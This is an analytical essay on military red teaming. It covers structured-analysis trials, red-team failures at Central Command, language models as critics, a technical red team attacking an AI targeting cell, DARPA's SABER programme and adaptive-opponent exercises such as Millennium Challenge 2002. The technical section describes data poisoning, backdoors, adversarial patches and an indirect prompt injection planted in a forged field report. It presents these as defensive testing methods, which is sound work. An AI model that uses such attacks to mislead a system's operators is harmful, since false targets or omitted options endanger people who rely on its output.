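Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran the best trial of analysis of competing hypotheses, reported in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience, to two groups of 25. One group received half a day's training in the technique and instructions to use it, while the other worked however it liked.

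They had to work out which of four invented tribes a randomly captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population. They also had 12 items of evidence about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how probable each item was in each tribe. The task therefore had a right answer, which the researchers calculated with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence.

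| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the evidence | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The last column shows how well the evidence alone fits each tribe. It fits the Acanda and the Conda best, and about equally well. The Conda are the right answer mainly because there are six times as many of them. Analysis of competing hypotheses has no step for population shares, so an analyst who follows it exactly will ignore the figure that separates these two tribes.

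| What the analysts did | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how telling each item was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion would survive changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
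| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

(The smaller totals leave out analysts whose written work did not allow a judgement.)

The training made people more thorough but hardly more accurate. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around the three-point gap runs from roughly 24 points worse to 29 points better. The trial also tested the technique as analysts use it in practice. Only five of the 25 kept to the evidence against each hypothesis, and most added up the evidence on both sides. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a second paper on the same trial, found that the trained analysts' probabilities were slightly less accurate and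 less coherent, meaning less consistent with one another.

According to a University of Texas summary, Welton Chang and colleagues had already questioned in *Restructuring Structured Techniques in Intelligence Analysis* (2018) whether such techniques help when nobody has a reliable measure of overcorrection. A technique meant to reduce an analyst's overconfidence can leave the analyst underconfident. This objection also applies to the premortem. Chang and colleagues also warned that these techniques can make judgements less consistent, and in the trial only one trained analyst scored the evidence consistently.

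Reviewers disagree about how much evidence supports structured analytic techniques. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which assessed 12 of them, found moderate to strong support for three, including analysis of competing hypotheses. But the earlier experiments that Dhami and colleagues review were small, one with 24 people, and in some the comparison group already knew the technique, so the 2019 trial probably deserves more weight.

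Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends structured techniques even if the gains in accuracy are modest, because they leave a record that others can review. But the record is useful only if it shows how the analyst decided. In the trial, nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a reviewer who read only the matrix would have misunderstood their reasoning.

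### How far the samples resemble a military staff

Experiments with students can show that imagining failure changes how people feel about a plan. They are weak evidence about whether a major will tell a colonel that the plan is bad, because students assessing a stranger's plan have no superior present and no months of work to defend. The torpedo experiment is closer to the military case because its participants were professional programme managers, but they had not written the plan either.

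The British analysts' work resembles one part of a staff's job. Dhami and colleagues argue that their result should hold in harder cases, because a technique that does not help with complete, accurate evidence is unlikely to help when evidence is missing or deceptive. That seems right for the rule about counting inconsistent evidence, but it is less convincing for the matrix as a memory aid, which might help more with 200 reports than with 12. The scenario also listed all four possible answers, and nearly everyone in both groups wrote them down. Planners often go wrong because the true explanation is not among those they are considering, and the trial could not test whether the technique helps them find it.

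The experiments also don't show whether a red team can get others to act on its objections. A participant who thought of a good objection could use it at once, but on a staff, someone else decides whether it changes anything.

### What happened to real warnings

Gerber's year on the red team of US Central Command, which is responsible for American operations in the Middle East, shows how an objection can get lost. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team argued that the Afghan forces might not be able to do this and that Assad might last longer than expected.

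The planners accepted that these outcomes were possible but left them out of the formal plans. Gerber blames the process, in which nobody could develop a formal contingency plan without an explicit order, planners had no incentive to complicate work that was already hard, and no rule required them to show decision-makers the alternatives. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad held power until December 2024.

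Events supported the red team on both points, but two cases that a former member chose in hindsight cannot show how often the team was right. A fair test would need the full list of assumptions the team challenged, including those that turned out to be sound. The cases are better evidence for the narrower claim that a red team can raise a serious doubt, persuade planners that the doubt is reasonable and still have no effect on the plan.

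The Defense Science Board had described this problem in 2003, when its chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Some teams failed because they were too close to the organisation they criticised, and either lost their independence or tried to guess what their sponsor wanted to hear. Others had so little contact with the planners or the decision that everyone treated them as just another outside critic. Some teams did not take the job seriously. Board members also recalled that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams themselves. Teams that leaked their findings lost the trust of the people they advised. The board added that red teams playing an adversary risk inventing an enemy who thinks like an American, or using players too weak to challenge the other side.

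The Central Command team seems to have failed because it was too far from the decision, since the planners heard its argument but did not have to pass it on. The Navy's search for threats to its missile submarines, the board's most successful example, avoided this because its team answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections. The causes of failure the board gives are informed opinion, drawn from interviews, cases and its members' experience, but they fit Gerber's account well.

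After the Arab attack of October 1973 surprised Israel, its military intelligence set up a permanent unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Having this unit was not enough to prevent a second disaster, the surprise Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The attack alone does not show why. The unit may have shared the prevailing view of Hamas, which would be a failure of criticism, or it may have disagreed and failed to persuade anyone, which would resemble what happened at Central Command. Anyone who uses the Israeli case to argue for or against devil's advocates needs to establish which of these happened.

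After the October 1973 war, CIA director William Colby proposed a formal devil's advocate for American intelligence, but the initiative failed, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*.

### A duty to answer the red team

Gerber's remedy is to require that the red team's findings go to the commander and that planners explain in writing why they set any finding aside. The model is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis. Gerber describes the 2015 revision as requiring analysts to identify the core assumptions in their products, present credible alternatives and document why they rejected them.

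At Central Command, such a rule would have required someone to explain in writing why the plan assumed that Afghan forces would hold, and the commander would have seen that explanation next to the red team's doubts. The planners might still have kept the assumption, but the command would have had a written reason to compare with later reports and a named person to ask about it. The Pentagon already imposes a comparable duty on the owners of computer networks after a cyber red team's attack.

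Neither Gerber nor the experiments show that written reasons lead to better plans. People may just get better at writing reasons. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, an Australian defence guide by Kardos and Dexter (2017), lists "defensive decision making" among the biases that affect military work. They use the term for choosing the option that is easiest to defend over the best one. A duty to explain every rejection could encourage this. A commander could reduce this risk by requiring a written answer only for findings that would change the plan if true.

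The directive may also be hard to apply elsewhere. According to War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, standards of this kind have gained acceptance only in the national intelligence agencies and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. Central Command, as one of these commands, should already be familiar with such standards, but a brigade would have to learn them from the beginning.

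Gerber also proposes repeating the check every time a staff updates its plan, and using forecasts to decide when an assumption needs attention early. If forecasters cut their estimate that a partner government will survive the year from 80 to 50 per cent, planners would have to review everything that depends on its survival. Only commands that plan continuously for complex regions would get permanent red teams, and other planners might get a two-hour module in their basic training.

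### When the critic is a language model

A headquarters without a red team can ask a language model to criticise its plan. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people who play devil's advocate often struggle to argue points they do not believe, so their objections are weak, but software can produce counterarguments whenever a team wants them.

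*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested four devil's advocates, built on a large language model, in groups that already had an AI model advising them on risk predictions. Some could converse with the group and others could not, and each argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority of the group. Those that argued against the AI's recommendation showed signs of helping groups follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes the benefit as dependent on the right conditions, and notes that such experiments use tasks with verifiable answers, which a choice between courses of action does not have.

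Rank complicates the matter further. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. The junior's share of a reward depended on what the seniors thought of the junior's cooperation. After every eight messages, an AI system added a counterargument to the group's discussion. This resembles a staff meeting more than most experiments do, because the junior has something to lose by disagreeing. When software supplies the counterargument, the group at least sees an objection without the junior risking anything.

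Researchers have also begun giving models the techniques that human red teams use. *Before the Action* (2026) ran 15 models on 988 cases, once with a plain request for hypotheses and once with a library of 12 structured techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses. It calls the effect of the techniques "conditional", so a headquarters cannot assume that naming a respected method in a model's instructions will improve the model's criticism of a plan.

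If the staff use one model to write a plan and another to criticise it, both may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but using models from different companies only partly solved the problem. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided.

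Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. For human forecasters it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

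3 ÷ (1 + 2*r*)

With *r* at 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, so the second and third add very little. With *r* at 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1. Officers who attended the same schools and read the same intelligence probably share more errors than a random crowd does, but they are unlikely to share as many as the models do.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote did not show which one. This is a reason for someone red-teaming a plan with several models to read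 a lone objection carefully, since a majority vote would discard it.

Suppose that the language model in the example cell drafts 100 courses of action and 10 contain a serious error. The staff gives all 100 to a second model that judges 90 per cent of drafts correctly. If the second model's ten mistakes are random, about one will be on a flawed draft, and it will catch the other nine errors. If the two models have similar weaknesses and six of the ten mistakes are on flawed drafts, it will catch only four errors. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases, so testing the second model alone would not reveal the difference. The staff would have to test it on drafts that the first model got wrong.

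Kim and colleagues measured this effect by using one model to mark the answers of others. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had itself got wrong. In a headquarters, officers could lose hours to false objections if a weak critic reviewed the work of a strong drafting model.

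A critic model that shares the planning model's errors can still find a missing step, an arithmetic error or an unstated assumption. It will be least useful where both models make the same factual mistake, and its approval may then make the staff more confident in that mistake. A very different model will not help if both are given the same outdated files, and a human critic with only those files would do no better.

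## How a technical red team attacks a system

An analytic red team that distrusts a headquarters' files can warn the commander about them, while a technical red team can plant a false record in the files and see whether it becomes a target. People often confuse technical red teaming with two cheaper kinds of security test.

### Scans, penetration tests and red team operations

In a vulnerability scan, a program checks each computer on a network against a catalogue of known faults and lists what it finds, such as servers that lack a security update. In a penetration test, people exploit such faults, within limits that the owner sets, to show how far an intruder could get. In a red team operation, the team pursues something an adversary would want, by whatever route works. Most of the defenders usually don't know about the operation in advance, so it also tests whether they notice the attack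 and how they respond.

A scan of the example cell's network might show that the imagery server is missing an update. A penetration tester might use that fault to log in and show that an intruder could replace an image. A red team would try to make the commander see a false target, and it might ignore the server if a forged report could achieve that.

The Pentagon first runs cooperative cyber tests, in which the defenders help, and then an adversarial assessment. There was no equivalent sequence for AI in 2025, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing on a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) research programme. At most, testers looked for weaknesses in an AI component on its own.

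### Planning the attack

Suppose the commander asks a technical red team to test the example cell before the concept goes into use. The commander and the team first agree on an objective specific enough to show whether the team has succeeded, such as getting one false nomination past the checking officers within ten days. "Test the AI" would be too vague.

Hiding a real missile launcher from the software would be a different objective and need different attacks. Fixing one of these failures can also make the other more likely. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose developers are rewarded for detecting attacks. They put avoiding missed attacks ahead of almost everything else when they train it, and it may then raise so many false alarms that troops cannot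 use it. Similarly, the cell's software might start to miss real targets if its owner adjusted it too far toward rejecting false ones.

The rules of engagement set out what the team may touch, when it may attack and who can stop the test. In a targeting cell the most important rule is that no planted target may reach a unit that could fire on it. The safest arrangement is to attack a copy of the system that runs on recorded data. If the test has to use the live system, a controller must know about every planted item and be able to remove it.

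The threat model describes the adversary that the team will imitate, including what the adversary wants, can reach and already knows. The Department of Defense relays a recommendation that testers use a threat model to identify likely threats and the failures each could cause, but warns that building and updating one usually takes considerable money and expertise. For the example cell, the team might imitate an enemy who controls the ground under the drones, can pass false reports through an informant and can see what the force strikes, but has no password to its computers. The team would need a separate threat model for a disloyal technician, because a system that resists the outside enemy could still be easy for the technician to attack.

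The team also needs an agreed level of access. With white-box access, it can inspect the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers learned in training. With black-box access, it can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box access lies between the two. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds a hidden-box level, at which the team presumably cannot even query the model. The example cell's imagined enemy has almost as little access. Full access helps the team find more attacks but gives weaker evidence of what an outsider could do, so a sensible compromise is to search with full access and then check which attacks still work without it.

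### What changes when the target contains a learned model

A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote, so when it fails, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty rule. A learned model derives its procedure from examples and stores it in many parameters (hundreds of millions in some image models), which rarely mean anything individually. The model can classify a lorry as a missile launcher while the code runs exactly as written, and a vulnerability scanner will not detect this error because it checks software against a list of known flaws.

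Learned models also fail under less predictable conditions. Engineers know that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and that radio conversation becomes much harder as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. The Department of Defense points out that there is usually no theory to predict where a learned model's performance will change in this way. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and failures may be scattered across ordinary as well as extreme conditions.

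This undermines a common way of testing, in which testers measure performance under a set of conditions and assume that it changes smoothly between them. The learned model in the example cell's image software might do well with the sun at 20, 40 and 60 degrees above the horizon but fail at 47 degrees on one kind of roof.

The department therefore wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. A planned sample of conditions may be enough for the average. For the worst case, it recommends red teaming as a search between the planned test points, with testers using each result to choose the next test. Software can automate the search, but the tools the department describes all require an approved simulation. The guidebook offers less help with language models because the department considered generative AI testing "still in its infancy" in early 2025.

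### Attacks on data, sensors, text and software

Bastian's briefing marks eight points between the outside world and the model's output where an adversary could interfere, and most of them lie outside the model. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

An attacker can plant a weakness in a model before anyone uses it by altering the examples it learns from, which security researchers call data poisoning. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation for the same programme, describes a case in which the poisoned model does badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges, so it would pass ordinary acceptance tests. Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally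 until its input contains a mark the attacker chose.

To demonstrate poisoning, a red team has to get its data into the store and then wait for the owner to train on it. DARPA does not guarantee its own attackers that this will happen. In the example cell, the team would ask whether the supplier retrains the software on nominations that officers have approved. If so, an enemy who gets decoys approved is also training the next version to nominate decoys.

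An attacker can also leave the model alone and change the sensor data it receives. Researchers have printed patterns that cause image models to misclassify the objects that carry them, and jamming or bright light can corrupt a sensor's data directly. Soldiers can also deceive sensors with nets and dummy vehicles, but that requires a different kind of test. Most of the published attacks took place in controlled settings, and DARPA treats their success as an upper bound on what would work in the field. A printed pattern in the field has to work from changing angles, in changing light and through glare and bad weather, and it may have to fool several sensors at once. Since the example cell combines imagery with written reports, the team would test whether a false image is enough by itself or needs a matching report.

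A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can write a document that the model will read can try to insert an instruction, an attack that researchers call indirect prompt injection. The drafting model in the example cell reads reports from the field, and a forged report could contain an instruction to leave out any course of action that uses the northern bridge. A report falsely saying that the bridge has been destroyed might work just as well. To find out which works, the team could plant one report with the hidden instruction, another with the false claim, and a third with neither.

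Testers can look for a milder form of the same weakness without imitating an attacker. The guidebook's methods include metamorphic testing, in which testers make a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing a word with a synonym. If the model drafts a different course of action when "lorry" becomes "truck", the staff should worry even if no enemy ever gives the model any input.

The rest of the route from sensor to officer is mostly ordinary software. An intruder could change a building's recorded use in the database or move a correct nomination to the wrong place on the map display. The Department of Defense warns that uneven security between components creates weak links, and that a fault in one component can cause failures in others. It also describes extraction, in which an adversary queries a model repeatedly to work out sensitive information. Extraction may do no immediate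 damage, but what the adversary learns can make the next attack easier.

### Evidence, repair and retest

Suppose the team attacking the example cell chooses forged reports. It plants 20 over ten days, each describing an ammunition depot in a building that is really empty. The software turns six of them into nominations. Officers reject four and approve two. The team has met its objective, and the controller removes the two approved nominations before they leave the cell.

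The team now needs evidence that will hold up if its findings are disputed, so it keeps the exact text of every report, the model version, the time, and a copy of what the approving officer saw. Good records matter more with learned models because small differences in input can change the result, and testers may be unable to recreate the original conditions. The team should also rerun the two successful reports and disclose the 18 that failed.

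The method's greatest strength is that a demonstrated failure is hard to dismiss. The planners at Central Command could agree that Assad might last longer than expected and still leave the plan unchanged. The owner of the cell's software can hardly claim that a false target would never get through when two have just done so. The owner can still dispute the test conditions, perhaps by arguing that no real informant could send 20 reports in ten days, but an intelligence officer could probably answer that narrower question.

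The team's report describes the attack as a chain of events. In this case, the cell accepted reports from an unverified source, the software nominated buildings without a matching image, and the officers checked the nominations against the same forged reports. The owner can stop this attack by preventing any one of these events, so the cheapest repair may not involve the model. For instance, the cell could refuse to nominate a building until it has a recent image.

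Retraining the model is another option, but it can make the model worse at something else. The Department of Defense also describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks whether the model is in a situation where its output is dependable and, if not, switches to a less capable but more reliable alternative. The monitor and the switch can also fail, and if the alternative is a person, testers have to allow for fatigue and response time. In the example cell, the alternative would be the six officers, who have no spare time in their schedule.

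After the repair, the team attacks again. It resubmits the original 20 reports and then writes new ones, because a retrained model may have learned to reject those 20 without getting better at rejecting other forgeries. It also reruns ordinary cases to check that real depots still produce nominations. The department advises testing a component again whenever developers retrain it. If a model keeps learning while in use, testers need to keep checking its worst-case performance as well as its average.

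### The medical chatbot test

The Pentagon has also tried red teaming with a crowd. The Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025) announced the results of one such test. The technology organisation Humane Intelligence ran it for the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tried three popular language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions.

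DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers from the military health system, who were instructed to imitate real situations using fictional patients. The organisers masked the models' identities to prevent bias. The volunteers were closer to future users than to professional attackers, so they were well placed to recognise bad medical advice but perhaps less likely to find an elaborate technical attack.

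The test produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases", or about four per participant. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics, but disclosed little else about them. The findings show that people with medical knowledge could find many plausible problems in these models, and they gave the department plenty of material for further tests.

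The count does not show how often the models go wrong, because the department did not publish the number of conversations. If each participant held 20 conversations, and no conversation produced more than one finding, about one conversation in five had a problem, but with 200 conversations each, the rate would be about one in 50. The department also did not state how many findings were duplicates, how many held up on review, how they divided among the three models or how serious they were, so a clumsy summary and a dangerous dose could each count as one finding.

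The number of findings also depends on effort and incentives. A larger crowd would probably have found more problems in the same models. According to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, the programme had offered a financial bounty in 2024 for finding bias in chatbots, and people who expect payment may search harder or report more doubtful cases. If a later test produced 400 findings, that number alone would not show that the chatbots had become twice as safe.

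The department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future products. These could be more useful than the count, since evaluators would put the same questions to every product. But a supplier who obtained the questions could train a model to answer them well, and a fixed set of questions cannot uncover new kinds of failure.

### DARPA's SABER programme

In March 2025, DARPA announced SABER, a 24-month programme to build a model red team for AI on the battlefield. It covers ground vehicles and drones that use AI to interpret what their sensors detect, but not language models. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme is needed because the security risks of such systems in operation "remain largely unknown".

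The programme has two exercises. In one, a driverless vehicle crosses rough ground to a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. In the other, drones fly reconnaissance or strike missions and the red team tries to make them fail. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. DARPA expects each experiment to last at least seven days. The first uses only existing attack methods, to provide a baseline.

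Much of SABER's design tries to avoid the artificial conditions of laboratory work. The attackers receive general information about the system but no passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors, so they have to gain access as well as cause a failure. The failure must also come from the AI. Under DARPA's rules, the team may corrupt sensor data so that a vehicle steers the wrong way, but it may not attack the steering directly. The experiments vary the team's level of access and how hard its attacks are to detect. The red team shares feedback with the defenders, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme.

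Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness, *R*, with this formula:

*R* = 1 ÷ (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights add up to 1. A smaller *P* means more damage, so *R* rises when attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper. (For the drones, the briefing lists the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, that would give a better attack a worse score, so the success rate under attack is presumably what Bastian meant.)

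If the vehicle averages 10 kilometres an hour normally and 6 under attack, *P* is 0.6. If time and cost are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is about 1.9. DARPA wants *R* to rise above the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth. The team could reach 40 per cent by cutting time and cost to about 0.27 each, without slowing the vehicle further. Some of the gain could also come from familiarity, since the team attacks the same kind of vehicle for nine months. A rising score would therefore show that the attackers had become more efficient, but not necessarily that they had found more dangerous weaknesses.

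DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise. In May 2026, Kitware (2026), a company developing physical attacks for SABER, still listed field tests as future work. For now, the programme has a careful design for testing battlefield AI but has provided no evidence of how vulnerable that AI is.

### Failure rates and deliberate search

Neither programme has published a failure rate. To measure one, testers need a sample of the cases the system will handle in ordinary use. If they picked 300 of the example cell's nominations at random, checked each against reliable independent information and found none wrong, that would not be enough to conclude that the software is almost never wrong.

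If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that would give a clean run only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

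*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Trials, all clean | Approximate upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong nominations this would allow, at 300 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 30 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 3 a day |
| 900 | 0.33% | 1 a day |
| 9,000 | 0.033% | 1 every ten days |

After 300 trials without a failure, a failure rate of 1 per cent is still possible, which would mean three wrong nominations a day. The software may be far better, but 300 trials are too few to show it. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, or nearly five wrong nominations a day. The number of trials in the last row of the table would require a full month of the cell's nominations, and someone would have to establish whether each one was correct.

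The bound also depends on the trials being representative and independent. If the 300 nominations came from ten flights, and the software tends to be right or wrong about a whole flight at once, the testers have closer to ten trials than 300. With no failures in ten trials, the bound is about 26 per cent. The shortcut gives 30 per cent because it is less accurate for small samples. Retraining creates a different model, so trials of the old version can't be used to bound the new one's failure rate.

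A red team looks for failures, so its attempts are not a representative sample. Suppose it shows the cell's software 500 altered images and 40 of them produce false nominations. That 8 per cent failure rate mostly reflects how the team searched. If the team had spent its last 400 attempts on small variations of its first success, it might have produced 300 false nominations from the same software. In ordinary use such images might never appear, and the failure rate would be much lower than 8 per cent. The rate could be much higher against an enemy who knew which images worked, because that enemy would use only those.

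The 3/*n* bound does not apply to an unsuccessful search either, even one of 300 attempts, because the team chose each attempt based on earlier results. How reassuring an unsuccessful search is depends on the team's skill, time and access, so the report needs to state all three.

Random trials can easily miss a rare failure that an enemy could exploit. A fault that affects one ordinary image in 100,000 has only about a 9 per cent chance of appearing in 9,000 trials, but an enemy who discovered what triggers it could cause it repeatedly.

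## Testing a concept of operations against an adaptive opponent

Even without finding an image that fools the example cell's software, an enemy can defeat the cell by keeping its launchers in garages until the drones have gone. The software can then work as designed and still nominate nothing worth striking. An armed force can test whether a concept of operations can cope with such an enemy by giving a red cell the enemy's resources and letting it try to win. A red cell that is allowed to change its behaviour in response to the other side is called an adaptive opponent. Planners usually call their own side Blue and the opponent Red.

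An analytic red team can argue that the enemy will hide its launchers, and a technical red team can show that a net over a launcher defeats the image software. A red cell actually hides the launchers, Blue tries something else, and Red responds. Red may win because it moves launchers faster than Blue can find them, even if Blue's reasoning is sound and its software has no fault. Blue may also need less than an hour to solve a problem that looked fatal on paper.

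### Hunting mobile missiles in J9901

An American experiment in 1999 and 2000, called J9901, tested a concept much like the example cell's. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, ran the experiment with US Joint Forces Command, which was then responsible for developing ways for the services to fight together. J9901 was the command's first joint experiment. The task, set in about 2015, was to find and destroy mobile ballistic missiles on the ground, ideally before the enemy launched any.

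Blue had a network of sensors and a team called the Critical Mobile Target Cell. The team's analysts tracked each target, asked for more sensor coverage when they needed it, and passed targets to colleagues who assigned weapons. The sensors, weapons and missiles were simulated, but people made the decisions on both sides.

*Red Teaming: A Means to Military Transformation* (Sandoz, 2001) describes how the red team worked, which Sandoz led and divided into three parts. The Red Experts decided what missiles, tactics and countermeasures an enemy might have by 2015. Intelligence estimates covered only the next three to five years, so scientists from Lincoln Laboratories added what would be technically feasible by 2015, and specialists who had tested missile tactics in the field added ways a clever enemy might adapt. A planning group then wrote firing and resupply plans for four missile brigades.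 The Red Cell carried out those plans in the simulation and could change them as it went.

Before the trials, the two sides held two "transparent war games". One team talked through its intended moves while the other listened and used group software to note improvements to its own concept. Then they swapped roles. This reduced the element of surprise, but both sides could fix obvious weaknesses before spending time on a full trial.

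The Red Experts also drew a "spider diagram" of ways to defeat Blue. Each leg showed one thing Red could vary, such as its decoys, concealment, the number of missiles or how much launchers blended into ordinary traffic. The experiment's designers used the diagram to choose which problems Blue would face.

Once the trials began, Blue got better at tracking and attacking the missile vehicles. The Red Cell responded by using deception, firing its missiles in salvos and staging more of its operations from towns, which degraded the performance of Blue's sensors. Blue then changed its own procedures, both during and between trials. Sandoz gives no figures for how far the sensors' performance fell or how much of it Blue recovered, so the account is better evidence that both sides adapted than that the concept worked.

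Red was not completely free, either. The left column of the table lists the limits Sandoz reports, and the right column gives what each limit probably kept the organisers from learning.

| Limit on Red | What the trials could not show |
|---|---|
| The simulation could put only so many other vehicles on the roads | Whether Blue could pick out launchers in heavy traffic |
| The simulation left out the effects of missiles on the ports where Blue's forces arrived | How much harm each missed launcher would do |
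| Red could not use its air defences aggressively | Whether Blue's sensors would survive long enough to find the launchers |
| In some trials, Red could make only limited use of hidden reloading sites | How Blue would do if Red concealed its whole supply of missiles |
| Red had to keep up a certain rate of fire and could not launch from towns or forests | Whether Blue could find an enemy who waited, or who fired from cover |

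Some of these limits made sense, because if Red had shot down the sensors on the first day, the organisers would have learned little about how the target cell managed them. But Red had also devised attacks on the sensors, jamming of Blue's communications, electronic decoys that switched on during launches, and disposable launchers, and the trials included none of these. Because Red mostly hid, the trials did not test how Blue would do against an enemy that attacked the network.

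### Millennium Challenge 2002

Two years later, Joint Forces Command ran a far larger test. In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, puts its cost at $250 million and counts 13,500 participants and 42 linked models and simulations. According to Myers, the hypothesis was that an improved joint headquarters, informed by an "operational net assessment" and using every instrument of national power, could win quickly against a determined enemy in 2007. The net assessment was meant to combine intelligence on an enemy's politics, economy and forces so that staff could predict the effects of an action.

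Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played a rogue commander who controlled the south of a Middle Eastern country. His *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in part in 2024, describes a force designed to give Blue's technology little to intercept. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers used flashing lights to clear aircraft for take-off. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft needed for an attack rehearsed it over land, and Blue did not react. After a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf the next morning, Van Riper decided to strike first, with aircraft, ships and missiles.

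A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The group controlling the experiment counted only four ships destroyed, all of other types, and the rest of the fleet went back into action. According to Van Riper, the group based its count on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

The control group restricted Red before the exercise and added more restrictions during it. Before the start, it barred Red from attacking Blue's forces as they deployed. Red could not start significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because there were too few people to run the simulation around the clock. Red also could not use chemical weapons. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Controllers had Red's air-defence radars switched on so that Blue could destroy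 them, and planned to turn off any that survived. On 5 August they told Red to script the surrender of two islands, because Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four.

Van Riper concluded that the organisers had settled the result by 31 July, and that they could honestly present the event only as training. General William Kernan, who led the command, rejected this at a Pentagon briefing, saying "We did not preconceive anything" (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The services had lent real troops and aircraft, and the C-17 transports were available for only 36 hours. In a war, Blue would have waited for a chemical attack to disperse or landed elsewhere, but in the experiment it could do neither.

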